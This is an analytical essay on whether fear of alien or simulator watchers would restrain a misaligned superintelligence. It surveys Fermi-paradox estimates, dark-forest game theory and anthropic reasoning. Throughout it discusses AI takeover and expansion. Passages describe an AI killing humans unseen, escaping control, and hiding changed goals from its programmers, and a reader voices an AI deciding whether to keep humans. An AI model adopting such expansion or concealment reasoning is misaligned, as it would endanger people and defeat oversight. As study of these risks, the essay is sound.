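# Would a misaligned superintelligence hold back for fear of more powerful civilizations?

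## The worry about retaliation and the reply that a capable AI would hold back

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, including strategy and science. An AI is misaligned when it has goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can and would use the Earth and its people as raw material. Most research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, concerns the harm such a machine could do to humans. Much less has been written about how other civilizations might respond to it if it expanded into space.

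Some of those writers see the risk of retaliation as a further reason to solve alignment. A machine that takes over one star system after another could provoke civilizations older and stronger than ours, and they might strike back at the machine or at the planet it came from. Other writers answer that a superintelligence would understand this danger at least as well as humans do and would hold back, whatever its goals. If they are right, the danger of retaliation comes mainly from crude or reckless expansion, and fear of outside powers adds little to the ordinary case for alignment.

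The whole debate is speculative. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical essay from 2026, compares the study of superintelligence with astrobiology because researchers in both fields have nothing to experiment on. Some of the arguments are still much better than others, and a few depend on assumptions that readers can examine.

### Watchers and the cosmic host

Watchers are any powers that could observe an Earth-made AI and punish it for its actions. They might be alien civilizations, AIs that such civilizations built, or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live. Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced civilization humans encounter will probably be an AI.

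Astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, even though a single one with modest spacecraft could have settled the galaxy long ago. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) reviews the main explanations. Intelligent life may be rare, or it may spread slowly. It may also already be here but hidden, treating Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve, which is known as the zoo hypothesis.

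Baum and colleagues also explain why aliens would probably be stronger than we are. Humans have had radio for about a century, a tiny fraction of the Earth's age, so any other civilization has very likely had far longer to develop. They conclude that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight. But they are comparing aliens with present-day humans. A superintelligence would narrow the gap, and how far depends on whether technology keeps improving for millions of years or levels off.

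The philosopher Nick Bostrom works with a broader idea. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences and gods would all qualify. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, on three main grounds:

- Simulation. Advanced civilizations could run vast numbers of human-like histories on their computers, and the people inside could not easily tell. If we live in such a history, at least one simulator exists.
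- A very large universe. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere and simply connected, then it is infinite and holds infinitely many advanced civilizations. Even a finite universe might be large enough to make some of them likely.
- A multiverse. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the rapid early growth of space, predict an enormous number of other universes. String theory seems to allow for many as well.

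These grounds support a host much better than they support watchers. A civilization so distant that its light will never reach us cannot see an Earth-made AI or send anything against it, and the same goes for one in another universe. About the part of the universe that we can observe, Bostrom is cautious: it may hold other civilizations, but this is "arguably not even likely". Simulators are the exception, since they would have physical access to everything in our world, although the purpose of the simulation might keep them from interfering. It is therefore quite consistent to believe in a cosmic host and to doubt that anyone is in a position to punish our AI. (Bostrom does describe a subtler channel, in which distant parties model each other's choices and adjust their own conduct accordingly.)

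Bostrom claims that a quarrelsome superintelligence may be unwelcome to the cosmic host, though he does not predict a strike. He also claims that humans have reason to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, the rules of conduct that the host's members may share and expect newcomers to follow. *What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the assumptions behind these claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognisable sense, some of them must be able to coordinate, they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large, some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are.

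### The argument from retaliation

Retaliation is harm that watchers do to the AI, Earth or both in response to the AI's expansion or conduct. The worry about it has five steps.

1. A misaligned superintelligence would probably expand openly, taking over matter and energy across space in ways that others can see.
2. Stronger powers may notice, and some of them would object.
3. They might respond with force against the AI or its planet of origin.
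4. An aligned AI would be less likely to provoke them.
5. Misalignment therefore costs more than the harm the AI itself does to people.

Expansion is the easiest part to defend, because extra matter and energy help with almost any large goal. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post from 2025, adds that the AI might spread fastest by radio, sending signals that lead a listening civilization to build and run a copy of it. Even distant civilizations would then have cause for concern. The post proposes that humans broadcast a warning while they still control the transmitters. It also says that if aliens are already observing Earth in secret, they are unlikely to allow a paperclip maximizer that could consume the galaxy, and they might stop it peacefully or by "total annihilation".

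Whether anyone would object depends on which civilizations exist. *What can we say about the cosmic host* sorts conceivable civilizations by temperament. Some want to shape large parts of the universe, while others have withdrawn into their own surroundings, hide, or do not care. There may be observers that refuse to interfere because contact would spoil a diversity they value. There may also be sleepers, which do as little computing as possible for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, and which would act mainly to keep others from taking the resources in their territory. Most of these civilizations are harmless, but the retaliation argument needs only one with the means and the will to retaliate, not a hostile majority or a shared code of norms.

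Baum and colleagues describe a moral motive that such a power might have. Aliens who value civilizations wherever they arise would ordinarily want ours to survive. But if they came to see it as a fast-growing threat to other civilizations, they might destroy it to protect them. They would have reason to act early, since a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues had humanity in mind, with its visible effect on the Earth's atmosphere, and they did not estimate how likely the scenario is. Their reasoning also applies fairly well to an AI, because an AI could expand far faster than humans have.

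An attack could use simple means. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, cites a calculation that a one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light would strike with the force of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, some twenty times the world's nuclear arsenal. Turchin also considers hidden machines near Earth that attack only once humanity crosses an unknown threshold. A power that wants no rivals inside its territory would have to stop humans from creating self-improving AI at all. An AI could not save itself from such a power by behaving well, because the power would object to the AI's existence.

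The claim that most needs support is that an aligned AI would provoke watchers less. Turchin counts an Earth-made AI as a danger to aliens whether or not it is friendly to humans, because a wave of probes sent out for our benefit would also take over planets where others live or might have evolved. Watchers who dislike expansion itself have no reason to ask whose goals it serves. Bostrom suggests one way alignment could matter to them. Human goals seem to be resource-satiable, meaning that modest resources nearly fulfil them. Most people, for example, would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a one per cent chance of a hundred. Misaligned AIs may more often have resource-hungry goals, for which each further unit of resources is worth about as much as the last. If so, an aligned AI would be easier for other civilizations to coexist with. Bostrom presents this as a conditional, and nobody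 yet knows whether the condition holds.

### The dark forest

Much of this writing draws on a bleaker picture of the cosmos, named after *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, the universe resembles a forest at night, full of armed hunters who keep quiet. Liu's characters start from two axioms. Survival is the first need of every civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. They add that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a weak civilization may suddenly leap ahead in technology. They conclude that a civilization does best to destroy any neighbour it discovers, and that every civilization that understands this stays silent.

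The dark forest argument is weaker than its fame suggests. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt it using game theory and showed that the two axioms do not yield the conclusion by themselves, because silence and first strikes become stable behaviour only under further conditions. Other analyses disagree about what those conditions are. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, include games in which an outsider immediately destroys any civilization that reveals its position. Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker argued in 2024 that the sight of one nearby civilization would suggest that there are many unseen ones and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking.

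Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, surveyed sixteen treatments of the problem and found that ten assume a fixed and known set of players. In space nobody can know the list to be complete. Dam's model has an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has located a neighbour. It can strike, collaborate or do neither. One of these courses gives it the longest expected survival if nobody else acts, and *m* is that course's lead over an alternative. The course remains better than the alternative, whatever else the agent believes, only so long as the agent puts the probability of an unseen party's acting no higher than

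*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)),

where *a* is the agent's chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it, and *n* is the number of later steps under consideration. Dam proves that *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), so this threshold is always below one half.

An example shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose the neighbour is certain to attack and its attacks succeed 99 times in 100. The agent's own strike succeeds nine times in ten, and *a* is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking first gives the agent 2.63 expected steps of survival and doing nothing gives 1.91, a lead of 0.72. The threshold is then about 0.445. It falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. Even against a known aggressor, striking first can stop being the better choice if third parties are likely enough to act, because a witness may attack the striker or help an agent that did not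 strike.

Watchers considering a strike on our AI face the same uncertainty about who else is watching, so the dark forest does not show whether they would attack or refrain. Dam says explicitly that the results are not a recommendation for any course of action. Above the threshold, striking is still the better choice under some beliefs about the unseen parties and the worse choice under others.

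A second difficulty with using the dark forest as an argument for alignment is that its hunters shoot at anyone they can see. An aligned AI that builds conspicuously around a thousand stars would be as good a target as a paperclip maximizer, so both would have reason to stay out of sight. Alignment would make a difference only if watchers cared how a newcomer behaves, as the protective aliens in Baum and colleagues' scenario do.

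### The reply that a capable AI would hold back

The restraint reply is that a capable AI would foresee retaliation and avoid provoking it, whatever its goals, because it could do little for those goals once destroyed. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would have to survive to keep making paperclips. The AI would need only a prudential reason to hold back, meaning one based on its own interests or goals, and not kindness or a sense of justice. Bostrom also expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms insofar as the reasons for doing so are prudential.

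People have made this argument in earnest for years, often in texts addressed to the AI itself. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, traces the practice back to Rolf Nelson, who tried to deter a future rogue AI in 2007. Nelson publicly promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would run copies of the rogue one in simulations and switch off any copy that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not one of the copies. Turchin's own message collects about forty arguments of this type, including that aliens may already be in the solar system and may punish an AI that kills humans. Turchin gives hidden aliens a probability below one per cent, but asks the AI to spend only a millionth of its resources on treating humans well. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

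In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They encouraged readers to spread copies so that it would reach the training data of later AI systems. They wrote for an AI that neither loves nor hates people and could use their atoms for something else. Many of their arguments have nothing to do with space. For instance, they argue that humans might prove useful later, or that the apparent chance to destroy humanity might be a trap.

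The four ask the AI to consider that extraterrestrials may be observing Earth now and may want the universe to stay roughly as it is. Such observers evidently do not object to biological life, since it still exists on Earth. An AI that exterminated this life and replaced it with something like paperclips might provoke a response that destroyed the AI. The four add that treating humans well could show other civilizations that the AI is trustworthy, and that even a small chance of meeting them would make this worthwhile. They also suggest that life may have spread to Earth and other planets from a common source, in which case some aliens would be our distant relatives and might resent our extinction.

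The letter shows that serious people hold the view, but its evidence for watchers is thin, because life on Earth would also have survived if nobody had been watching. The letter also presents sparing humans and leaving the rest of the universe alone as a single request, though an AI could treat them separately. One reader, answering as the AI, said it would keep humans for as long as it was unsure whether they were useful, and would settle that question once it was powerful enough.

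Later versions of the reply are blunter. *ASI Game Theory* argues in a few lines that ours would probably not be the first superintelligence, that older ones would be stronger, and that hostile expansion risks a possibly infinite loss for a finite gain. *The Simulation Gambit* makes simulators the watchers and assigns a payoff of minus infinity to an AI that misbehaves during a test, so any chance of being in a test is reason enough to behave. That argument depends entirely on the infinite penalty. An AI that counts its destruction as a very large but finite loss has to consider how probable the test is. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* starts from a model of fast-expanding civilizations and argues that an AI which accepted the model would expect to meet peers one day, and would take them into account when deciding what to do with humanity.

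Even the proposal to warn aliens relies partly on the idea that a capable AI would hold back. A defender of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* compared the broadcast to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is in the room and means to kill you. You do not know whether any police are outside, but you hope Jack will reconsider.

*Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* supports the argument for restraint but excludes AIs that do not weigh their own survival against other things, such as paperclip maximizers. As worded, this exclusion is too broad, because a paperclip maximizer has a strong reason to survive so that it can make more paperclips. An AI that values its survival but is willing to risk it is a harder case for the argument.

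### What has to be true for the reply to work

The reply is really a bundle of claims, and it is easier to judge once they are apart. Six conditions matter.

1. The AI considers watchers. It has to think of them before it does anything conspicuous that it cannot undo.
2. It finds them likely enough. A bare possibility will not outweigh the gains from expansion unless the AI treats the possible loss as enormous.
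3. Restraint serves its goals. This depends on how much the AI would give up by holding back, and on whether holding back would in fact lower the chance of a strike. Against watchers who attack every self-improving AI, it would not.
4. Restraint beats hiding, outrunning or attacking. A cautious AI might choose quiet expansion, which means spreading by small, slow or hidden probes that are hard to detect. It might also try to grow too large to punish, or strike first.
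5. The AI can keep its copies and rivals in line. A decision to hold back achieves little if a distant copy drifts from its instructions, or if another AI from Earth launches its own probes.
6. An aligned AI would not be much more careful. The retaliation argument is about the extra cost of misalignment, which is the expected harm from retaliation with a misaligned AI minus the same harm with an aligned one.

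The comparison with an aligned AI matters because the first five conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree. If a misaligned AI were certain to keep out of trouble, it would provoke no retaliation, and there would be nothing to compare. If it were only fairly careful, the answer would depend on whether an aligned AI, perhaps working for impatient humans, would be any better at avoiding retaliation.

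If all six hold, the argument from retaliation would give almost no reason to pursue alignment. Dangerous watchers might still exist, but the risk of provoking them would come from systems that are powerful enough to send out self-copying probes but too crude to consider who might see them, and from people who launch such probes themselves. Preventing this requires competent systems and control over who may launch what, and a misaligned AI could be as competent as an aligned one.

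None of this would make a misaligned AI safe for humans. The reply is that a capable AI would avoid provoking outside powers, and it could do that while killing everyone on Earth. The killing would be confined to one planet and might not be visible from another star. Watchers who fear expansion would have no reason to act against an AI that then stayed where it was. Fear of the watchers would protect people only if the AI believed that the watchers cared about humans in particular and would find out what had happened to them. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Miller ask the AI to take that possibility seriously, but they offer little evidence that it is true.

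## Would the AI think of watchers, and how likely would it find them?

A superintelligence would almost certainly think of watchers, because the argument is already public in Bostrom's paper, Turchin's message and the 2023 open letter. An AI that had read none of them could reconstruct the idea from the age of the galaxy and the scale of its own plans. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms and at understanding why following them might benefit it. The exception would be an AI whose designers had deliberately kept it from considering whether anyone might be watching.

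### An AI built not to think about aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, has proposed such a restriction. He would have early AIs not think about distant minds unless their makers were extremely confident of the AIs' values and robustness, since no known task for early AIs requires it. An AI that wonders why it sees no sign of aliens may start to model the superintelligences that could exist, and Yudkowsky sees several ways for this to go wrong. A model good enough to predict a hostile superintelligence might amount to one, running inside the AI and trying to escape. The AI might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation run by such a being, and begin to act on that being's wishes. It might also give in to blackmail, if it worked out that an imagined paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI adopted the maximizer's goals and hid the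 change from its programmers. A detailed model of an alien civilization might also contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence did not worry him. He added that people who raise strange-sounding dangers with little justification make it harder to get real ones taken seriously. Yudkowsky answered that the danger arises when an AI has great computing power but its goals keep it from using most of that power. He said that something smaller and hostile, without such limits, could then grow inside the AI.

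A safety measure of this kind could remove the foresight that the restraint reply relies on. An AI with a blind spot for aliens might launch probes without considering who could see them. But Yudkowsky has in mind systems with limited tasks, and a system that kept to those tasks would not be settling the galaxy. A misaligned AI that had escaped control would have good reason to repair the blind spot, since it cannot avoid threats that it cannot think about. The blind spot would be a problem if it outlasted the other controls. Careful developers are also more likely to install it than careless ones, so an aligned AI could have less foresight about watchers than a misaligned one.

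### The quiet sky

An AI without the blind spot would start from the same evidence human astronomers have, which is mostly the absence of any sign of other civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 argument from that absence. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could send probes throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Hart's upper limit was two million years, a tiny fraction of the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years. In 1980 Frank Tipler applied the argument to self-replicating probes, which would copy themselves from local material and could fill the galaxy without further help from their makers. Nobody has found a trace of such probes, so Hart and Tipler concluded that no civilization in our galaxy has ever launched them, and that probably none has existed.

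Other civilizations should have had plenty of time to develop. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that the galaxy's rocky planets are on average about 7 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the average civilization would be 2.5 billion years ahead of us.

The argument counts strongly against the existence of civilizations that expand openly, but much less against those that stay at home. Crawford considers an optimistic case in which one new civilization appears in the galaxy every year and each lasts a thousand years. About a thousand would exist now, the nearest probably several thousand light-years away, and our searches could easily have missed them all. About ten billion others would have died out, and they could not punish anyone unless they had left working machines behind.

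Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilizations might build machines that hunt self-replicating probes. Such hunters would clearly count as watchers, and they would explain why we see no probes. However, Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites later work by Duncan Forgan, who found that hunters would not generally reduce the number of probes by much.

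The more confidently we expected other civilizations, the more surprising it is that we have detected none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that most estimates are far too confident because they multiply single best guesses for uncertain quantities. Their example has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has about a hundred civilizations, and an empty galaxy is almost impossible. If one instead repeatedly draws every factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the runs, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

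Using ranges based on current science, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe, before taking the silence into account. The silence raises these figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The absence of settlers has a much larger effect than failed searches for radio signals, which change the figures by only a few points.

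As Sandberg and colleagues stress, these figures describe the state of our knowledge. They depend mostly on one unknown, how easily life begins. They also rest on the assumption that we would notice aliens if they were there. Any systematic reason for missing them moves the estimates back towards what they were before anyone looked. Deliberate hiding would be such a reason, so the highest figures apply only to neighbours who do not hide.

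### Rivals who have not arrived yet

An AI with no other civilization nearby today could still meet one later. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation for why humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life has to pass several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise much later than we did, on planets of longer-lived stars. But "grabby" civilizations would expand fast, visibly change the space they take and keep others from arising there, so a civilization like ours could only appear before they arrived. The paper estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, we do not see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only a little ahead of them.

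These rivals are not yet watchers, because nothing an Earth-made AI did could reach them for a very long time. The model also makes closer neighbours unlikely. Suppose grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones that last a million years on average. Then we should expect even one other quiet civilization in the galaxy now only if the chance of a quiet one turning grabby is below about one in ten million. A zookeeper that prevented expansion could keep the chance that low. But Hanson and colleagues exclude zoos by assumption, so an AI could not use their result as evidence against one. Kipping points out that their account of evolution as a series of very unlikely steps is also disputed.

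Kipping does without that account and extends Hart and Tipler's reasoning to the space between galaxies. The model concerns "infections", a neutral name for anything that spreads by itself and leaves no room for observers like us. It has three inputs: how often infections start, how fast they travel and how early they could begin. The share of galaxies infected by today is

*f* = 1 − e<sup>−*kλ*</sup>,

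where *λ* is the rate at which infections start in each galaxy, and *k* combines their speed, the time available and the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, with a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of all galaxies would be infected by now if one in a million had ever started an infection. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would do. The change from half full to almost completely full is also abrupt, because a tenfold increase in *λ* takes the share from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

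Our galaxy appears to be free of infection. Either infections are extraordinarily rare, then, or we live in one of the remaining gaps.

An AI about to spread through space would want to know why such expansions are rare. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, remarks that even if alien species tended to live like monks, their accidents with badly designed superintelligences could be among the largest observable events in the universe. Astronomers have seen no such event. Perhaps hardly any civilizations get as far as building a superintelligence. Technology may also level off early, as *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes, in which case we might have neighbours but none able to police the galaxy. If many civilizations do build superintelligences, those machines must hold back, be stopped, or spread too quietly for us to notice.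 *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) explores this last possibility. If an AI believed civilizations were common, it would therefore have to take watchers more seriously because no expansion is visible.

### Watchers who hide

Crawford thinks the explanation for the Fermi paradox may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning that either civilizations have been very rare or somebody is deliberately leaving us alone. Crawford leans towards rarity, because a zoo in a crowded galaxy works only if every civilization keeps the same rules, and nobody has given a good reason why they all would. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that the finite speed of light makes it even harder for civilizations to hide together, since they have to coordinate across enormous distances. Both objections are weaker if a single old power arrived first and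 enforces its own rules, because it has only its own machines to control.

Crawford is not persuaded that reports of unexplained objects in the sky are evidence of alien visits. Only an assumption connects the objects with aliens, and if visitors were here today, the galaxy would have to be full of civilizations, for which there is no other sign.

Hidden watchers may still leave traces. Any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and the pressure of starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. Even a civilization careful to stay hidden might be unable to keep these specks from drifting into the solar system, so Crawford recommends searching the soil of the Moon and planets for microscopic fragments of manufactured alloys. Finding some would show that a civilization had once been active in the galaxy, but not that anybody was watching now. Telescopes might also find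 many planets rich in life and none with technology. That would hint that civilizations were hiding, but it would fit equally well with technology being rare.

A search of this kind would not reveal simulators, because they would control what the sky looks like. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* still offers a reason to take them seriously. If the arrival of superintelligence is the most important event in history, it is strange that we live so close to it. One explanation is that most of history is fake and somebody is running a simulation to see how the event turns out. A new superintelligence would have more reason than any human to wonder about this, because its creation would be the event. But the inference depends on how often anyone runs such simulations, and the AI would have no data on that.

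### How anthropic reasoning moves the answer

Philosophers disagree about how to use our own existence as evidence about other civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were a random draw from the observers of your kind who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives hypotheses extra weight in proportion to how many such observers would exist if they were true. As Olson (2020) explains in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, SSA favours conditions that would make us typical, while SIA favours conditions that were more likely to produce us.

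The choice between SIA and SSA can reverse the answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both assumptions to the same model. Under SIA, one should be almost certain that many grabby civilizations will exist in the part of the universe that we could ever affect, while under one version of SSA, one should be about 85 per cent confident that none will. The 85 per cent figure depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

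In Kipping's model, SSA gives almost no guidance on how full the universe is, because even in a nearly full one, observers like us would live in the gaps and see what we see. SIA favours the universe with the most civilizations like ours. Their number is proportional to *λ*e<sup>−*kλ*</sup>, because a higher rate *λ* produces more civilizations but leaves less room for them. This number is largest when *kλ* = 1, when the universe is about 63 per cent full.

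*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses similar reasoning to argue that many planets in our own galaxy should have life. Universes in which life can travel between stars would contain perhaps a billion times more civilizations than universes in which it can't, so we probably live in one where it can. The title refers to a standard objection to SIA, that a philosopher who relied on it could be nearly sure the universe is crowded without making any astronomical observations. Kipping concedes that nobody has a definitive theory of anthropic reasoning. An AI might find one, or it might have to divide its confidence among several theories, as a cautious human would.

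### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that, before considering the sky, the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody is within reach, a 30 per cent chance of visible expanders and a 10 per cent chance of hidden watchers. The probability of a quiet sky is 1 if nobody is there, 0.01 if there are visible expanders, and 0.9 if there are hidden watchers, since they might reveal themselves by mistake.

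Under Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of a quiet sky in that case, which gives 0.6, 0.003 and 0.09. Dividing each by their total, 0.693, gives about 86.6 per cent for nobody, 0.4 per cent for visible expanders and 13 per cent for hidden watchers. If one hidden watcher in five would punish expansion, the chance that the AI faces punishing watchers is about 2.6 per cent.

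Other starting beliefs give quite different results:

| Nobody / visible expanders / hidden watchers at the start | Hidden watchers, given a quiet sky | Punishing watchers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 per cent | 13 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 69 / 30 / 1 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 40 / 30 / 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 10 / 80 / 10 per cent | 45 per cent | 9 per cent |

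An AI that starts with only a 1 per cent probability of hidden watchers, close to Turchin's own estimate, ends up putting the chance of punishment at about one in 400. The result is more surprising for the AI that starts with an 80 per cent probability of visible expanders. It initially thinks hidden watchers no more likely than the AI in the original example does, but it is almost sure that somebody is out there. The silence then rules out visible expanders, which leaves hidden watchers about as likely as nobody being there.

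The anthropic assumption can matter just as much. Suppose that visible expanders and hidden watchers each imply ten times as many civilizations like ours as an empty neighbourhood does. An AI that accepts SIA would multiply the weights of both hypotheses by ten, and in the original example the chance of watchers who punish would rise from 2.6 to about 12 per cent. The speed of expansion matters too. If visible expanders travel so fast that we would usually see nothing before they arrived, the chance of a quiet sky when they exist might be 0.5. Without the SIA weighting, the AI would then put the chance of visible expanders at 18 per cent and the chance of hidden watchers who punish at 2.1 per cent.

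The one-in-five estimate is the weakest number, because nobody knows anything about the temperament of hidden watchers. The final probability is directly proportional to this estimate. The example also leaves out simulators, who would raise the total probability. Whether a chance of a few per cent would restrain the AI depends on what it stood to gain and lose.

### Whether more intelligence would settle the question

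A superintelligence could improve on invented numbers. It might work out how easily life begins through calculation and chemical experiments, which would remove the largest uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate. It might also resolve the dispute between SSA and SIA. But it would have to search the Moon to find out whether an old machine lies under the dust there, because reasoning alone can't settle that.

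A superintelligence could search the solar system using few resources and without being conspicuous. How much it learned from finding nothing would depend on how well watchers hide. In the original example, finding nothing cuts the chance of punishment from 2.6 to 0.3 per cent if the search would expose nine hidden watchers in ten, but only to 2.4 per cent if it would expose one in ten. Crawford assumes that advanced civilizations could stay hidden if they wanted to. A civilization two billion years ahead could presumably evade a new AI's search.

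Distance also limits what the AI can observe. The AI sees a star a thousand light-years away as it was a thousand years ago. If it does something provocative, it must wait at least two thousand years to see how anyone there responds.

The AI's uncertainty about watchers may also shrink over time, which would weaken its motive for restraint. Bostrom observes that some prudential reasons for good conduct depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed agent may no longer have. He is writing about later generations of humans, but the point applies equally well to an AI. An AI that held back only because it might not be alone could begin to expand after a long enough search had found nobody.

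### A warning sent to Andromeda

The proposal to warn aliens is partly meant to preserve that uncertainty. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests aiming a short, repeating message at Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, using existing transmitters such as NASA's Deep Space Network. Aliens around nearby stars probably know our situation already, since Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Distant aliens would benefit more because they would have more time to prepare between the warning and the AI's arrival.

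Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take about five million years to arrive. A misaligned AI would have to wait that long before it could conclude that nobody was there. According to the post, this would reduce what the AI could gain in the short term by destroying humans. The message could also include a request that its recipients treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a selfish reason to spare humans.

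The post concedes that aliens who believed the warning might distrust everything Earth sent afterwards, even if humans later built an aligned AI. It also concedes that most people would find the project strange, which could damage the credibility of AI safety work.

One reader asked how much energy a broadcast in all directions would need to rise above the background noise and still look artificial. A supporter answered that a signal sent to Andromeda would reach many stars at once, and that the recipients might have enormous receivers. But an AI could make the same calculation and might conclude that nobody was likely to hear. Another critic argued that if civilizations are common, the older ones would have hidden probes everywhere and could tell the younger ones about Earth themselves, so the broadcast would change nothing.

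The warning might also fail to make the AI wait. Light takes about five million years to reach Andromeda and return whether or not humans send a message, so the warning adds only the chance that somebody there is prepared. The AI also doesn't have to rule watchers out before it acts. If it already considers them very unlikely, a faint signal from human transmitters gives it little reason to wait that long. The warning would be most likely to work on an AI that already took distant watchers seriously.

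## Would holding back serve the AI's goals?

An AI that thinks more powerful civilizations might be watching still has to weigh the chance of a strike against what it would give up by staying small. *ASI Game Theory* argues that this calculation is easy because limited resources cap the gain from hostile expansion, while the possible loss is infinite. It concludes that even a modest chance of meeting an older superintelligence should deter any AI that can reason about probabilities.

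One reader objected that, depending on the AI's reward function, the truth might be almost the opposite. The author answered by citing the unknowns and the infinite loss again. But the objection is a good one, because how much an AI stands to lose depends on what it wants, and for most goals the loss is limited.

If watchers destroy a paperclip maximizer, it loses the paperclips it would otherwise have made. Limited resources cap that loss, just as they cap the reward. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues more generally that a destroyed system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. Destruction is therefore usually no worse than achieving nothing.

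An AI could in principle regard its own destruction as infinitely bad. Expanding and staying at home both carry some chance of destruction, so both would have an infinite expected loss, and the AI could not rank them by expected loss. It might instead choose whichever made destruction less likely. Such an AI would be cautious, but the restraint reply is supposed to apply whatever the AI wants.

### A rule for when to hold back

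Suppose the AI can either stay small, which is safe, or expand openly. Let *u* measure how fully it achieves its goal, with destruction counting as 0, and let *r* be the probability that watchers destroy it if it expands. An AI that maximizes expected value will expand when

(1 − *r*) × *u*(large) > *u*(small),

so it holds back only if

*r* > 1 − *u*(small)/*u*(large).

The right-hand side is the share of its possible success that the AI gives up by staying small. If a small AI could achieve 90 per cent of what a large one could, any chance of destruction above 10 per cent would restrain it.

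Here, "small" means one star system and "large" means 10<sup>20</sup> of them, about a billion galaxies the size of ours. The answer differs greatly among three kinds of goal.

- Linear. Each star system is worth as much as the last, as it would be for a simple paperclip maximizer. By staying small, the AI gives up all but one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of what it could have, so it holds back only if destruction is all but certain.
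- Logarithmic. With *R* star systems, *u* = ln(1 + *R*), so each one adds less than the one before. One system is worth 0.69 and 10<sup>20</sup> are worth 46.05. The AI holds back only if the chance of destruction is above about 98.5 per cent.
- Satiable. Here *u* = *R*/(*R* + 0.01), which can never exceed 1. One system already gives the AI 99 per cent of all it could ever achieve, so it holds back if the chance of destruction is above about 1 per cent.

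In the earlier worked example, the chance that punishing watchers exist was 2.6 per cent. Even if such watchers never failed, only the satiable AI would hold back.

Logarithmic utility would not be enough to make the AI hold back, which is surprising because economists often use a logarithm to describe how cautious people are with money. A logarithm never levels off, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about 2.3 to the total, and going from one star system to 10<sup>20</sup> takes twenty such increases. Restraint therefore requires more than mildly diminishing returns, because the AI's existing resources must be nearly enough to complete its goal.

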